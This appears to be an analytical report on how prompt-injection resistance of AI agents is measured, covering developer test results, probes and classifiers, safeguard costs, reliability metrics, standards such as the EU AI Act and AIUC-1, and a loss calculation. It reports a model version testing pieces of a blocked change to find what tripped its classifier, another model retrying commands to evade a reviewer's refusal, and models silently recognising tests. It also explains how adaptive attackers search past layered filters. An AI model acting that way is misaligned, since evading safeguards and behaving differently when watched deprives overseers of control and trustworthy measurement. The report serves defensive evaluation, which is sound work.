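Anthropic's probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In the July coding test, they cut the per-attempt rate by about 70% for both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In computer use, they reduced Opus 4.8's rate much less, from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 8. That rise is probably chance, since the runs with and without probes were separate. In September, probes did not change the computer-use rates of Fable 5.1 or of Opus 5 with reasoning, but there were only two successful attacks to prevent for Fable 5.1 and five for Opus 5.

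In the browser, Anthropic tested a stronger combination called auto mode, which adds a second classifier that can block dangerous actions. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8's rate in July fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, with one of 129 environments broken. In September, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in 110 environments. This is the best result for any safeguard in these cards, but the attackers had written their texts for an earlier model, and there's no sign in the card that they revised them to get past auto mode. Going by Nasr and colleagues' results, an attacker who practised against both classifiers would probably do better.

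A safeguard against misuse can make an agent easier to hijack. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects hacking-related requests and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Coding scenarios with injected attacks often trigger it. In the test with the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger Shade, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and all the successes were again among them, which implies that roughly 89% of those requests ended in a hijacking.

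The fallback probably also explains why Opus 5's rate under the earlier Shade rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests in the September test, and its July rate of 7.03% is high enough to account for the whole increase.

Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests from the stronger Shade with no successful attacks, but this doesn't show that it is nearly immune, because the classifier determined which requests reached the model. If the most dangerous attacks were also the ones that looked most like hacking, Fable 5.1 received only the weaker ones. Anthropic would have to run the model with the fallback off to measure how it does alone. Without probes, the relevant rate for a customer is 56.87%, because the customer buys the whole system.

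### When the failure rates of two layers can be multiplied

Suppose the email assistant obeys 10% of injected instructions, and a filter misses 10% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 1% of attacks will succeed, which is correct only if the attacks that fool the assistant are no more likely than others to get past the filter.

Take 100 attacks, of which 10 fool the assistant and 10 escape the filter. If the two groups are unrelated, one attack on average will be in both. If they are the same 10 attacks, all 10 get through and the filter has achieved nothing. If they don't overlap, none gets through. In general, with m(x) as the chance that attack x fools the model and b(x) as the chance that it escapes the filter, the combined rate is

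average of m(x)·b(x) = (average m) × (average b) + covariance of m and b

Testers can multiply the two averages when the covariance is close to zero, which may be the case if a layer fails for reasons unrelated to the attack. For example, if a filter is offline 1% of the time for maintenance, and attackers can't tell when, the chance that it is off during a given attack is 1%.

Two language models that read the same text are less likely to fail independently. A polite message that resembles a normal business instruction can get past both, while a crude one may fail against both. The results with the stronger Shade give some evidence of this. Probes stopped about 80% of successful attacks on Opus 5, cutting the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%. On Sonnet 5, they stopped only about 19%, cutting the rate from 19.47% to 15.76%. Multiplying Sonnet 5's rate without probes by the share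 of attacks that got past them on Opus 5 would have predicted about 3.9%, a quarter of the measured rate.

The choice of model mattered far less once the probes were on. Opus 5 was nearly five times as easy to hijack as Sonnet 5 without probes, but only about 1.2 times as easy with them. This may be because Sonnet 5 already resists the obvious attacks that probes catch, so the attacks that still work on it are the subtle ones.

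Anthropic stated in July that the two layers of auto mode fail independently, because one inspects incoming data and the other outgoing actions. Inspecting different points helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. For example, both layers could miss an injected request to share a document with a "new supplier", because the request and the resulting action could each look ordinary. The browser tests report results only with both layers on or both off, so they don't show how often one layer catches what the other misses.

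Independent layers also give less protection against an attacker who can search. If 1 attack in 100 fools the agent and 1 in 100 independently gets past the filter, about 1 in 10,000 does both. An attacker with a private copy of the system may be able to try 10,000 texts automatically, then reuse the one that works. The filter makes this search 100 times longer, which may well discourage many attackers, but it doesn't make the final attack 100 times less reliable. The safest practice is to test the complete system against an attacker who can learn from every layer, and to report how many attacks succeed against it.

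### What safeguards cost

An operator can reach a violation rate of zero by switching the agent off, so readers need to consider the rate alongside the work the agent still does. The most visible drawback of a safeguard is that it blocks legitimate work. If the email assistant reads 10,000 messages a month, 2 of which contain injections, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, the filter will block about 100 harmless messages a month and at most 2 attacks. Employees who see 50 false alarms for each real one will probably start to ignore the alarms or ask for the filter to be removed.

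Nasr and colleagues found that filters had more false positives than the other kinds of defence. Anthropic writes that Fable 5.1's misuse classifiers will still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic's account of the injection tests gives no false-positive rate for the probes or auto mode, so customers know roughly how much the probes reduce successful attacks but not how often they would interrupt ordinary work.

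False alarms can also lead an agent to work around its safeguards. During internal use, a classifier wrongly blocked a code change proposed by an intermediate version of Opus 5. The model ran the classifier on its own machine and tested pieces of the change to find out which part triggered the block. Anthropic saw attempts to get around classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. OpenAI tested for the same behaviour by having an automated reviewer refuse an action and watching what the agent did next. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

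Some safeguards require more computing time or make the agent less capable. MELON roughly doubles the computation, because it runs the agent twice. Fable 5.1's fallback gives the customer an older model's answer, which happened in about half of the coding runs on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Utility under attack is the share of user tasks that an agent completes correctly while an attack is present. It distinguishes an agent that ignores a malicious email and summarises the rest of the inbox from one that stops work as soon as it sees something suspicious. Both have an attack success rate of zero, but the second agent's safeguard lets anyone who can send an email stop the user from getting a summary, which is another kind of attack. Neither Anthropic's September account of its injection tests nor OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra reports this measure, though OpenAI says that its training aims to preserve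 legitimate work.

### What developers publish

Anthropic publishes the most detail of the large developers covered here. Its cards separate settings, give results by both attempt and scenario, show results with and without probes, and explain how Gray Swan trains Shade. They also include unflattering details, such as the 90.93% figure and the labelling error. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, because Anthropic doesn't publish the scenarios or the attacks, and the July card doesn't name the models used to train the stronger version of Shade. Earlier cards included a live bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model directly, but Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the July card.

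OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card doesn't state how many attacks or scenarios these percentages are based on, or break them down by setting. OpenAI generates the attacks with GPT-Red, which it also trains its models against. For jailbreaks, it made half the test prompts with a separate attacker that it had kept out of training, but the card mentions no such precaution for injections.

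The improvement was smaller on an outside test. OpenAI's internal failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while the 15-attempt rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a factor of about 3. Counting 15 attempts shrinks such ratios a little, but probably not enough to explain the difference. OpenAI also ran Astra on Gray Swan's benchmark with safeguards enabled, so the model itself may have improved by less. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0% on almost the same set of attacks, without injection-specific safeguards.

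The internal and external tests rank OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the internal indirect rates as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, which would make Luna the safest. On Gray Swan's benchmark, as Anthropic reported it in July, Luna was the most vulnerable, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. TechRepublic rightly warns that the internal percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. Because the external ranking is reversed, they may also be an unreliable guide to which model to buy.

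*How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains Google's method. In its example, an agent summarises an email that contains a malicious instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent discloses sensitive information. Several automated attacks rewrite the email in response to the agent's behaviour. Google wants these attacks to be as strong as possible, because weak ones reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. That principle is right, and the success criterion is clear enough for a program to check. Anthropic's September card gives an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a recent Google model. This is the card's best result for a model from a developer other than Anthropic.

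All these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the September card. The new system card, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has its own section on prompt injection. A buyer of Fable 5.2 should use that section, since a small change to the fallback alone could greatly alter the coding rate.

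### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In its July card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 voiced this suspicion less often than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, though Anthropic couldn't identify why. But analyses of the model's internal activity found cases in which it was aware of being graded without mentioning it, so counting only stated suspicions will miss some cases. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should consider the card's alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

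In prompt injection tests, a model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful, which would make the measured rate too low. But if it concludes that the scenario is fictional, it may be more willing to send a fictional client's file to a fictional address, which would make the rate too high. Neither developer separates its injection results by whether the model suspected a test, so the published rates don't show which effect is larger.

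It also matters whether the model refuses because it recognises the attack or because it recognises that it is being tested. If the email assistant refuses because a message looks like an injection, it should refuse the same message in a real inbox, but it may not if it was reacting to an inbox of six emails from people with invented-sounding names. A tester could separate the two by planting identical attacks in an artificial inbox and in a copy of a genuine one, then comparing the rates. OpenAI already tests for unprompted misbehaviour in a similar way, by replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with the new model. Planting injections in replays like these would be a natural next step.

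If Opus 5 suspected it was being tested, that can't have protected it much against the stronger Shade, which succeeded in nine attempts out of ten. Such suspicion is a greater concern when the attack success rate is close to zero, as in the 110 browser environments where no attack succeeded. There, a few refusals that wouldn't have happened in real use could have kept a weakness from being found.

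## What reliability companies, standards and laws ask for

A test can show that attackers hijack an agent in 0.2% or 20% of attempts, but somebody has to decide what rate is acceptable before the agent can pass or fail. Companies, standards bodies, certifiers and governments could all set that limit. So far, the EU's AI Act, NIST's work on agent security, OWASP's guidance and the AIUC-1 certification standard do not set a maximum attack success rate. Researchers and engineers have done more to define reliability in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to make the agent fail.

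### Success in every run

An agent that does the same job every week has to succeed repeatedly. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance of success in all k runs. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k is p^k. If the email assistant compiles a weekly client report correctly 90% of the time, the chance of eight correct reports in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%.

| Success per run | All 8 runs correct | All 100 runs correct |
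|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 92% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of eight correct reports, the assistant would need to succeed 98.7% of the time.

As with repeated attacks, an average across tasks can mislead. If the assistant always succeeds on 90 kinds of report and always fails on the other 10, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. It is much easier to work with than an assistant with the same average that fails at random, because users can learn which 10 kinds to write themselves.

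Small samples also make pass^k look better than it is. If an agent succeeds in 9 of 10 runs, raising 90% to the eighth power gives a pass^8 of 43%. Estimating it from all possible sets of eight runs, as is done for repeated attacks, gives 20%.

In a security test, a run succeeds when the agent resists the attack, so pass^k is one minus the k-attempt attack success rate. In ordinary use the user chooses k, as when a manager who wants eight reports runs the assistant eight times, but an attacker can keep trying until an attempt works.

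### The Princeton reliability metrics

pass^k only covers whether an agent succeeds. A group at Princeton, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed a broader definition based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They measure four dimensions with twelve metrics:

- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time it repeats a task
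- robustness: how much of its accuracy remains when a tool fails, a data format changes or the user rewords the request
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails
- safety: how often it breaks a constraint, and how serious the violations are

For outcome consistency, the tester runs each of T tasks several times and records pₜ, the share of runs on task t that succeeded. The score is

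C = (1/T) · Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. It also scores 1 if all five fail, because the metric is meant to be independent of accuracy. A company that required only high consistency could therefore end up with an agent that fails every task.

Running each task five times, as Rabanser and colleagues did, gives an erratic agent too high a score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2. An early preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so anyone adopting the metric should use the formula from the published version.

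The safety score is

S = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

where the second factor is the average severity of the runs that contain a violation. A language model judges each run, and a violation counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on whether its severity is low, medium or high. If the email assistant leaks a client file in 1% of tasks, it scores 0.99. If it makes a trivial mistake about formatting rules in 4% of tasks, it also scores 0.99. Few operators would be indifferent between those two assistants. The largest possible severity is only four times the smallest, while the real costs of an agent's mistakes can differ by a factor of thousands.

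Because averages can hide rare disasters, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of the other three dimensions, and recommend treating safety as a hard constraint. They also suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot into production, but they leave the organisation to choose the minimum.

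Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

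Over those two years, reliability improved much less than accuracy, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the request was merely rephrased. Recent models were better at estimating their overall accuracy, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

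The general finding is believable, but the size of the gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the researchers built the score. Robustness to tool failures was close to its maximum for most models, so that part of the average had little room to improve. The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample, and each benchmark used only one way of connecting the model to its tools.

The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but explicitly excludes adversarial attacks, so a good score doesn't show that an agent is hard to hijack. For example, an agent that obeys the same planted instruction every time is perfectly consistent. One of the τ-bench constraints concerns resisting attempts to get around the airline's policy, but the benchmark's simulated customers don't search for weaknesses as a red team would.

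### What companies do in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers prepare agents for real use. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, then concentrated on 86 systems in production or pilot use. They used a 1990 engineering definition of reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment.

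Practitioners considered reliability their main problem. Asked for their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But the practices Pan and colleagues describe mostly limit what the agent can do, and they include no target failure rate. In 68% of deployed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One agent that investigates system failures can only read data and write a report, and engineers decide whether to change anything. Other teams run their agent's changes in a sandbox first or give the agent no more access than its user has.

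Many of these teams would have struggled to state a failure rate. Of the 20 interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected results and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparing versions in live use. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the output, and 52% used a language model as a judge. Some failures also take a long time to appear. A team whose agent prepares insurance approvals for clinicians may learn of a mistake only when a patient's treatment is delayed or somebody loses money.

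Companies can accept a less reliable agent when a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's bad suggestion, but a customer-service agent that issues refunds without review can pay out a wrong one before anyone catches the mistake.

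The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put the quality of the agent's work ahead of security, and expected restrictions such as read-only access to provide security as well. Such restrictions stop some attacks, since an agent that can't change a database can't delete it, even if it follows instructions in a malicious email. But 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data, and an agent that can read a client file and send a message can leak the file without changing any data.

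These are the habits of teams that had already deployed an agent and agreed to discuss it, and many of the teams came from the researchers' professional networks. The data are also about a year old, and companies may well let agents work longer without review now.

The slogan "five nines" (99.999%) sets a much higher standard than anything in the study. Telecoms and cloud companies use it for availability, where it allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A hijacked agent still counts as available as long as it keeps answering. If the slogan instead means that 99,999 of every 100,000 tasks must succeed, a tester would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. A buyer can put such a target in a contract or service-level agreement, but it will be hard to enforce unless the contract also specifies what counts as a task, what counts as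 a failure and who decides. For attacks, the contract would also have to specify the attacker and the number of attempts.

### Safety integrity levels and the aviation target

Other industries do set numerical limits. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant, for instance, might act less than once a year, so the standard limits its probability of failing when needed. For a function that operates often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour:

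| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Rabanser and colleagues cite as a precedent for agents the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, establishing that rate by testing a single aircraft would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

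Agents don't fit this calculation well, even when nobody attacks them. The numerical limits in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. For design mistakes, including software bugs, the standard prescribes development and checking methods instead, because a bug causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise rather than at random. A language model's weakness to a particular text is closer to a bug than to a worn-out relay. Two copies of the same model are also likely to fail on the same input, so adding a second copy protects much less than adding a second relay.

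An attacker also makes the units unsuitable. If each malicious email counts as a demand on the email assistant to protect a client file, the assistant's 3% failure rate falls within the limits for SIL 1. But an attacker can send a hundred emails and will probably succeed with at least one, whereas emergencies at a chemical plant aren't created to find one that the shutdown system can't handle. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 4, an attacker who could automate 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A rate per hour has the same problem, since the number of attacks in an hour depends on the attacker.

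Standards for safes are a closer model because they test resistance to deliberate attack. In the US, a safe rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of work by testers using specified tools. The rating describes the effort the safe resisted but doesn't predict how many burglaries will succeed. A comparable requirement for an agent might be that an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario breaks no more than a given share of the scenarios. Unlike a safe's rating, an agent's would need frequent renewal because attack tools for agents improve within months.

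### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the legal provision closest to a reliability requirement for agents. It applies to high-risk systems, which include those used to select job applicants. It would probably cover the recruiter's CV-scoring model that David C describes, but probably not an ordinary email assistant.

According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics were used. It must also take measures, suited to the system's risks and context, against attacks such as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Article 15 doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a frequency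 for adversarial testing.

Other articles do require testing. Under Article 9, as adopted in 2024, a provider must test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, which must suit the system's purpose. Article 55 explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only from developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that builds an agent on such a model uses different tools, data and rules, so the developer's test may be weak evidence of that agent's reliability.

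More precise figures could come later. *Article 15*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness. European standards bodies are also writing harmonised standards, and a provider that follows them can presume it complies with the parts of the Act they cover. That work was still under way on 27 November 2026, when Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about it in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The finished standards might set numerical limits for some uses or only describe how to choose them.

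The EU amended the AI Act this year, and the Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Government and industry guidance

In the United States, NIST is still preparing its guidance on agents. In January 2026, it used a notice in the Federal Register (2026) to ask companies and researchers for examples and recommendations on agent security, partly to help CAISI develop ways to measure it. CAISI has since argued that red-teaming competitions and comparative benchmarks can help users understand the risks of different models, but it hasn't made any score mandatory.

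NIST also plans to adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, to several kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists two proposed sets of controls, one for single agents and one for groups of agents. (The name follows an executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".) At that point, NIST had released an outline only for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify.

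On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, but it doesn't require anyone to run tests. Shared definitions are useful because two testers can't agree on a limit for indirect prompt injection if they define it differently.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It recommends regular adversarial testing but doesn't set an interval or a pass mark. OWASP also has a separate list for agents. Both lists are voluntary, though a customer can make them part of a contract.

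The Australian government goes further for its own agencies. Under *Statement 28* of its technical standard for AI, agencies "must" test a system's safety measures, including with incorrect or harmful inputs, and "must" test its reliability over an extended period and under extreme conditions. The standard says they "should" also red-team the system, so an agency could meet the mandatory criteria without doing so.

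### The AIUC-1 certificate

The most specific testing schedule comes from AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents run by a private company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC reproduced the July 2026 version in its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Accredited outside auditors check a company's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate.

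AIUC-1 calls for adversarial testing at least every three months. Its suggested methods include prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls. Outside experts must also test at least every three months whether the agent makes unauthorised tool calls, produces harmful or out-of-scope output, or invents facts. Under the standard, the company should assign someone to fix each weakness and set a deadline based on its severity.

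The requirements and controls for adversarial testing and tool calls don't set a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum number of attempts. Unless auditors apply their own limit, two certified agents could have very different violation rates. One red team might make 50 attempts in a quarter and another 50,000. A buyer should ask for the number of attempts and violations in the latest test, and which model version and tools it covered.

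AIUC-1 contains one performance figure, which concerns changes to an agent. A company must decide which changes need formal approval, and the standard's examples include changes that move evaluation results by 10% in either direction. That threshold may be sensible for task success, but it is far too loose for rare violations. If an agent resists 99.5% of attacks before an update and 90% afterwards, its score has fallen by less than 10%, but attackers succeed 20 times as often. Changing the model or removing a safeguard needs approval anyway, so the problem mainly affects smaller changes, such as an edit to one of the agent's tools.

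Test results can also go out of date within a quarter. Opus 5's violation rate in coding jumped between July and September, mostly because the attacker was stronger, and both tests fell within one testing interval. AIUC's own recommendation to the Financial Stability Board would cover this case, because it calls for reassessing an agent after any material change, including new models, tools and permissions and changes in the threats the agent faces.

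The standard relies less on human approval than the companies studied by Pan and colleagues did. Under the standard, a certified company "should" restrict the agent to approved tools and cap its transactions, but it "may" have a person confirm sensitive actions. A cap limits the loss even when nobody notices the attack, whereas a person who approves hundreds of routine actions a day could easily approve a malicious one.

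AIUC acknowledges that it profits when companies pay for outside assurance, that reliance on a few assessors could give many firms the same false confidence, and that a certificate doesn't guarantee safety. For financial firms, it recommends tracking the number and value of the transactions an agent can make, the sensitivity of the records it can read, and how long the firm would need to detect and reverse a mistake. A firm could use these figures and the expected number of attacks to work out its own limit. In AIUC's example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, the assessor records the acceptance criteria and test results, and the financial institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

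## Calculating whether a failure rate is acceptable

Since no standard gives a company a maximum violation rate for its agent, the company has to work one out. It needs four numbers: the exposure N, which is how many hostile inputs reach the agent in a year; the violation rate v per hostile input; the average loss L from a violation; and the yearly value B of the agent's work. If hostile inputs succeed independently of one another, then:

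- expected violations = N·v
- probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − v)^N
- expected loss = N·v·L

Security managers call the expected loss per year the annualised loss expectancy. Analysts who use FAIR, a common method for quantifying information risk, calculate a similar figure by estimating how often attackers will act, how often they will succeed and how much each success will cost.

In this example, the email assistant reads 10,000 messages a day. We assume that one message in 10,000 is hostile (365 a year), that an average violation costs $50,000, and that the assistant's work is worth $150,000 a year after running costs. The violation rates are those Anthropic measured for single attempts against Claude Opus 5 (0.2%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (0.5%).

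| | v = 0.2% | v = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected violations a year | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one | 52% | 84% |
| Expected yearly loss | $36,500 | $91,000 |

Even at a failure rate of 0.2%, this company is slightly more likely than not to suffer a violation within a year. How serious a given rate is depends on how many hostile inputs the agent meets. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". At that rate, the email assistant would average nearly four violations a year, while an agent that meets one hostile input a year would average about one a century.

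### Deriving a maximum rate

A company that cares only about averages can deploy the agent if the expected loss is below the value of the agent's work. The highest acceptable failure rate is then B / (N·L), or 0.82% in the example, and both models' rates are below it.

A company may instead limit the chance q of having any violation in a year. The highest acceptable rate is then

v = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/N)

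With q = 1% and 365 hostile messages, this gives 0.00275%, or roughly one success in 36,000 attempts. This limit is about 300 times stricter than the one based on averages, and both models exceed it by a wide margin.

The sensible limit depends on how much a violation costs. At a 1% yearly chance of a violation, the expected loss equals the value of the agent's work only if a violation costs 100 times that value, or $15 million here. A company facing losses on that scale has good reason to insist on 1%. If a violation costs $50,000, insisting on 1% would mean giving up $150,000 of work to avoid an expected loss of $36,500.

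It is hardly practical to show by testing alone that an agent meets the 1% limit. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 109,000 independent attempts without a success, which equals 298 years of the company's hostile mail. At any level of exposure, showing that an agent meets a 1% yearly limit with 95% confidence takes about 298 times as many attempts, all unsuccessful, as the agent will face in a year.

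Published tests are far smaller. Anthropic's chart of results for its Chrome browser agent bases each rate on about 2,200 to 3,200 attacks. The lowest rate was 1.4%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Even if 3,200 independent attacks had all failed, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 0.094%, which still allows a 29% chance of a violation in a year with 365 hostile inputs. A company that insists on a yearly chance of at most 1% will need another kind of evidence, such as proof that the agent has no tool that can send a file outside the company.

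### How many hostile inputs arrive

The figure of one hostile message in 10,000 is a guess. Researchers have measured injected content in other channels, and the results differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The highest figure comes from recruitment. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 CVs for text that software would extract but a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white page, and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. But more than 90% of these contained only hidden keywords, such as a list of programming skills, with no instruction to the model. Based on the paper's reported shares, roughly 140 CVs contained instructions, or about 1 in 1,400. A recruiter should probably use the 1% figure, since hidden keywords can also put the wrong person on a shortlist. An operator worried about stolen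 files should use 1 in 1,400.

Zhang and colleagues treat their 1% as a lower bound. They read 100 CVs that both of their detectors had passed and found no hidden injections, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% among the passed CVs, which would be three times as many as they flagged. However, the detector's precision was 86.1%, so about one in seven flagged CVs probably contained no injection.

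Injections are much rarer on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known injection phrases and their variants, and found validated matches on 9,676 pages, about 1 in 124,000. An agent that read 10,000 random pages a day would meet about 29 of them in a year. Many came from site owners trying to detect AI crawlers or keep them away, so far fewer than 29 would be attempts at theft. The search could miss injections with unfamiliar wording or in languages other than English. An agent's exposure also depends on which sites it visits, since the study found lower rates on the most popular sites and higher rates in some categories, including job listings and shopping.

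The best evidence on email comes from Sublime, a security firm that sells protection against these attacks. In *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, Bertiger and Wescott report that most injections the firm encounters are meant to make an AI spam filter classify a phishing message as harmless. One sender hid the text of an Adidas newsletter in a fake storage warning by setting the font size to zero. Attacks on agents that manage a mailbox were mostly demonstrations, and Bertiger and Wescott expect few real ones until such agents are common. They don't say how many messages they examined, so their account doesn't provide a value for N. It does suggest that exposure will grow as agents become popular, even if the agents don't change.

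Whether injections are becoming more common depends on the channel. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that malicious injections on web pages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site authors. At that pace, exposure would triple in a year. In one of the two CV collections, by contrast, the share of CVs with hidden injections fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in late 2025. More recently, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools aimed at agents, so last year's counts may underestimate next year's attacks.

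Only messages that the assistant reads count towards exposure. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public challenge similar to this example, participants wrote emails meant to trigger unauthorised tool calls by an assistant. The organisers varied the assistant's model, its defences and how it retrieved messages. An assistant that opens only the messages relevant to a user's question should meet fewer attacks than one that reads the whole inbox, unless attackers learn to make their messages look relevant.

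### Varying the inputs

Because so little is known about exposure, the company should repeat the calculation with ten times fewer and ten times more hostile messages. This gives a range from 1 hostile message in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which includes the measured rate of instructions in CVs and comes close to the rate for web pages.

The company should also replace the measured violation rate with its upper confidence bound. If Anthropic got its 0.2% by trying each of the benchmark's 1,130 attacks once, about 2 succeeded, and the 95% upper bound is 0.56%. The true bound is probably higher, because those attacks share only 28 scenarios.

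| Hostile messages a year | Chance of a violation, v = 0.2% | Expected loss, v = 0.2% | Chance of a violation, v = 0.56% | Expected loss, v = 0.56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.5 | 7% | $3,650 | 19% | $10,200 |
| 365 | 52% | $36,500 | 87% | $102,000 |
| 3,650 | 99.9% | $365,000 | over 99.9% | $1,020,000 |

The assistant's work is worth $150,000, so it pays for itself in the first two rows even at the upper bound. In the last row, it loses money even at 0.2%. For this company, finding out its exposure matters more than choosing between a model with a 0.2% failure rate and one with 0.5%.

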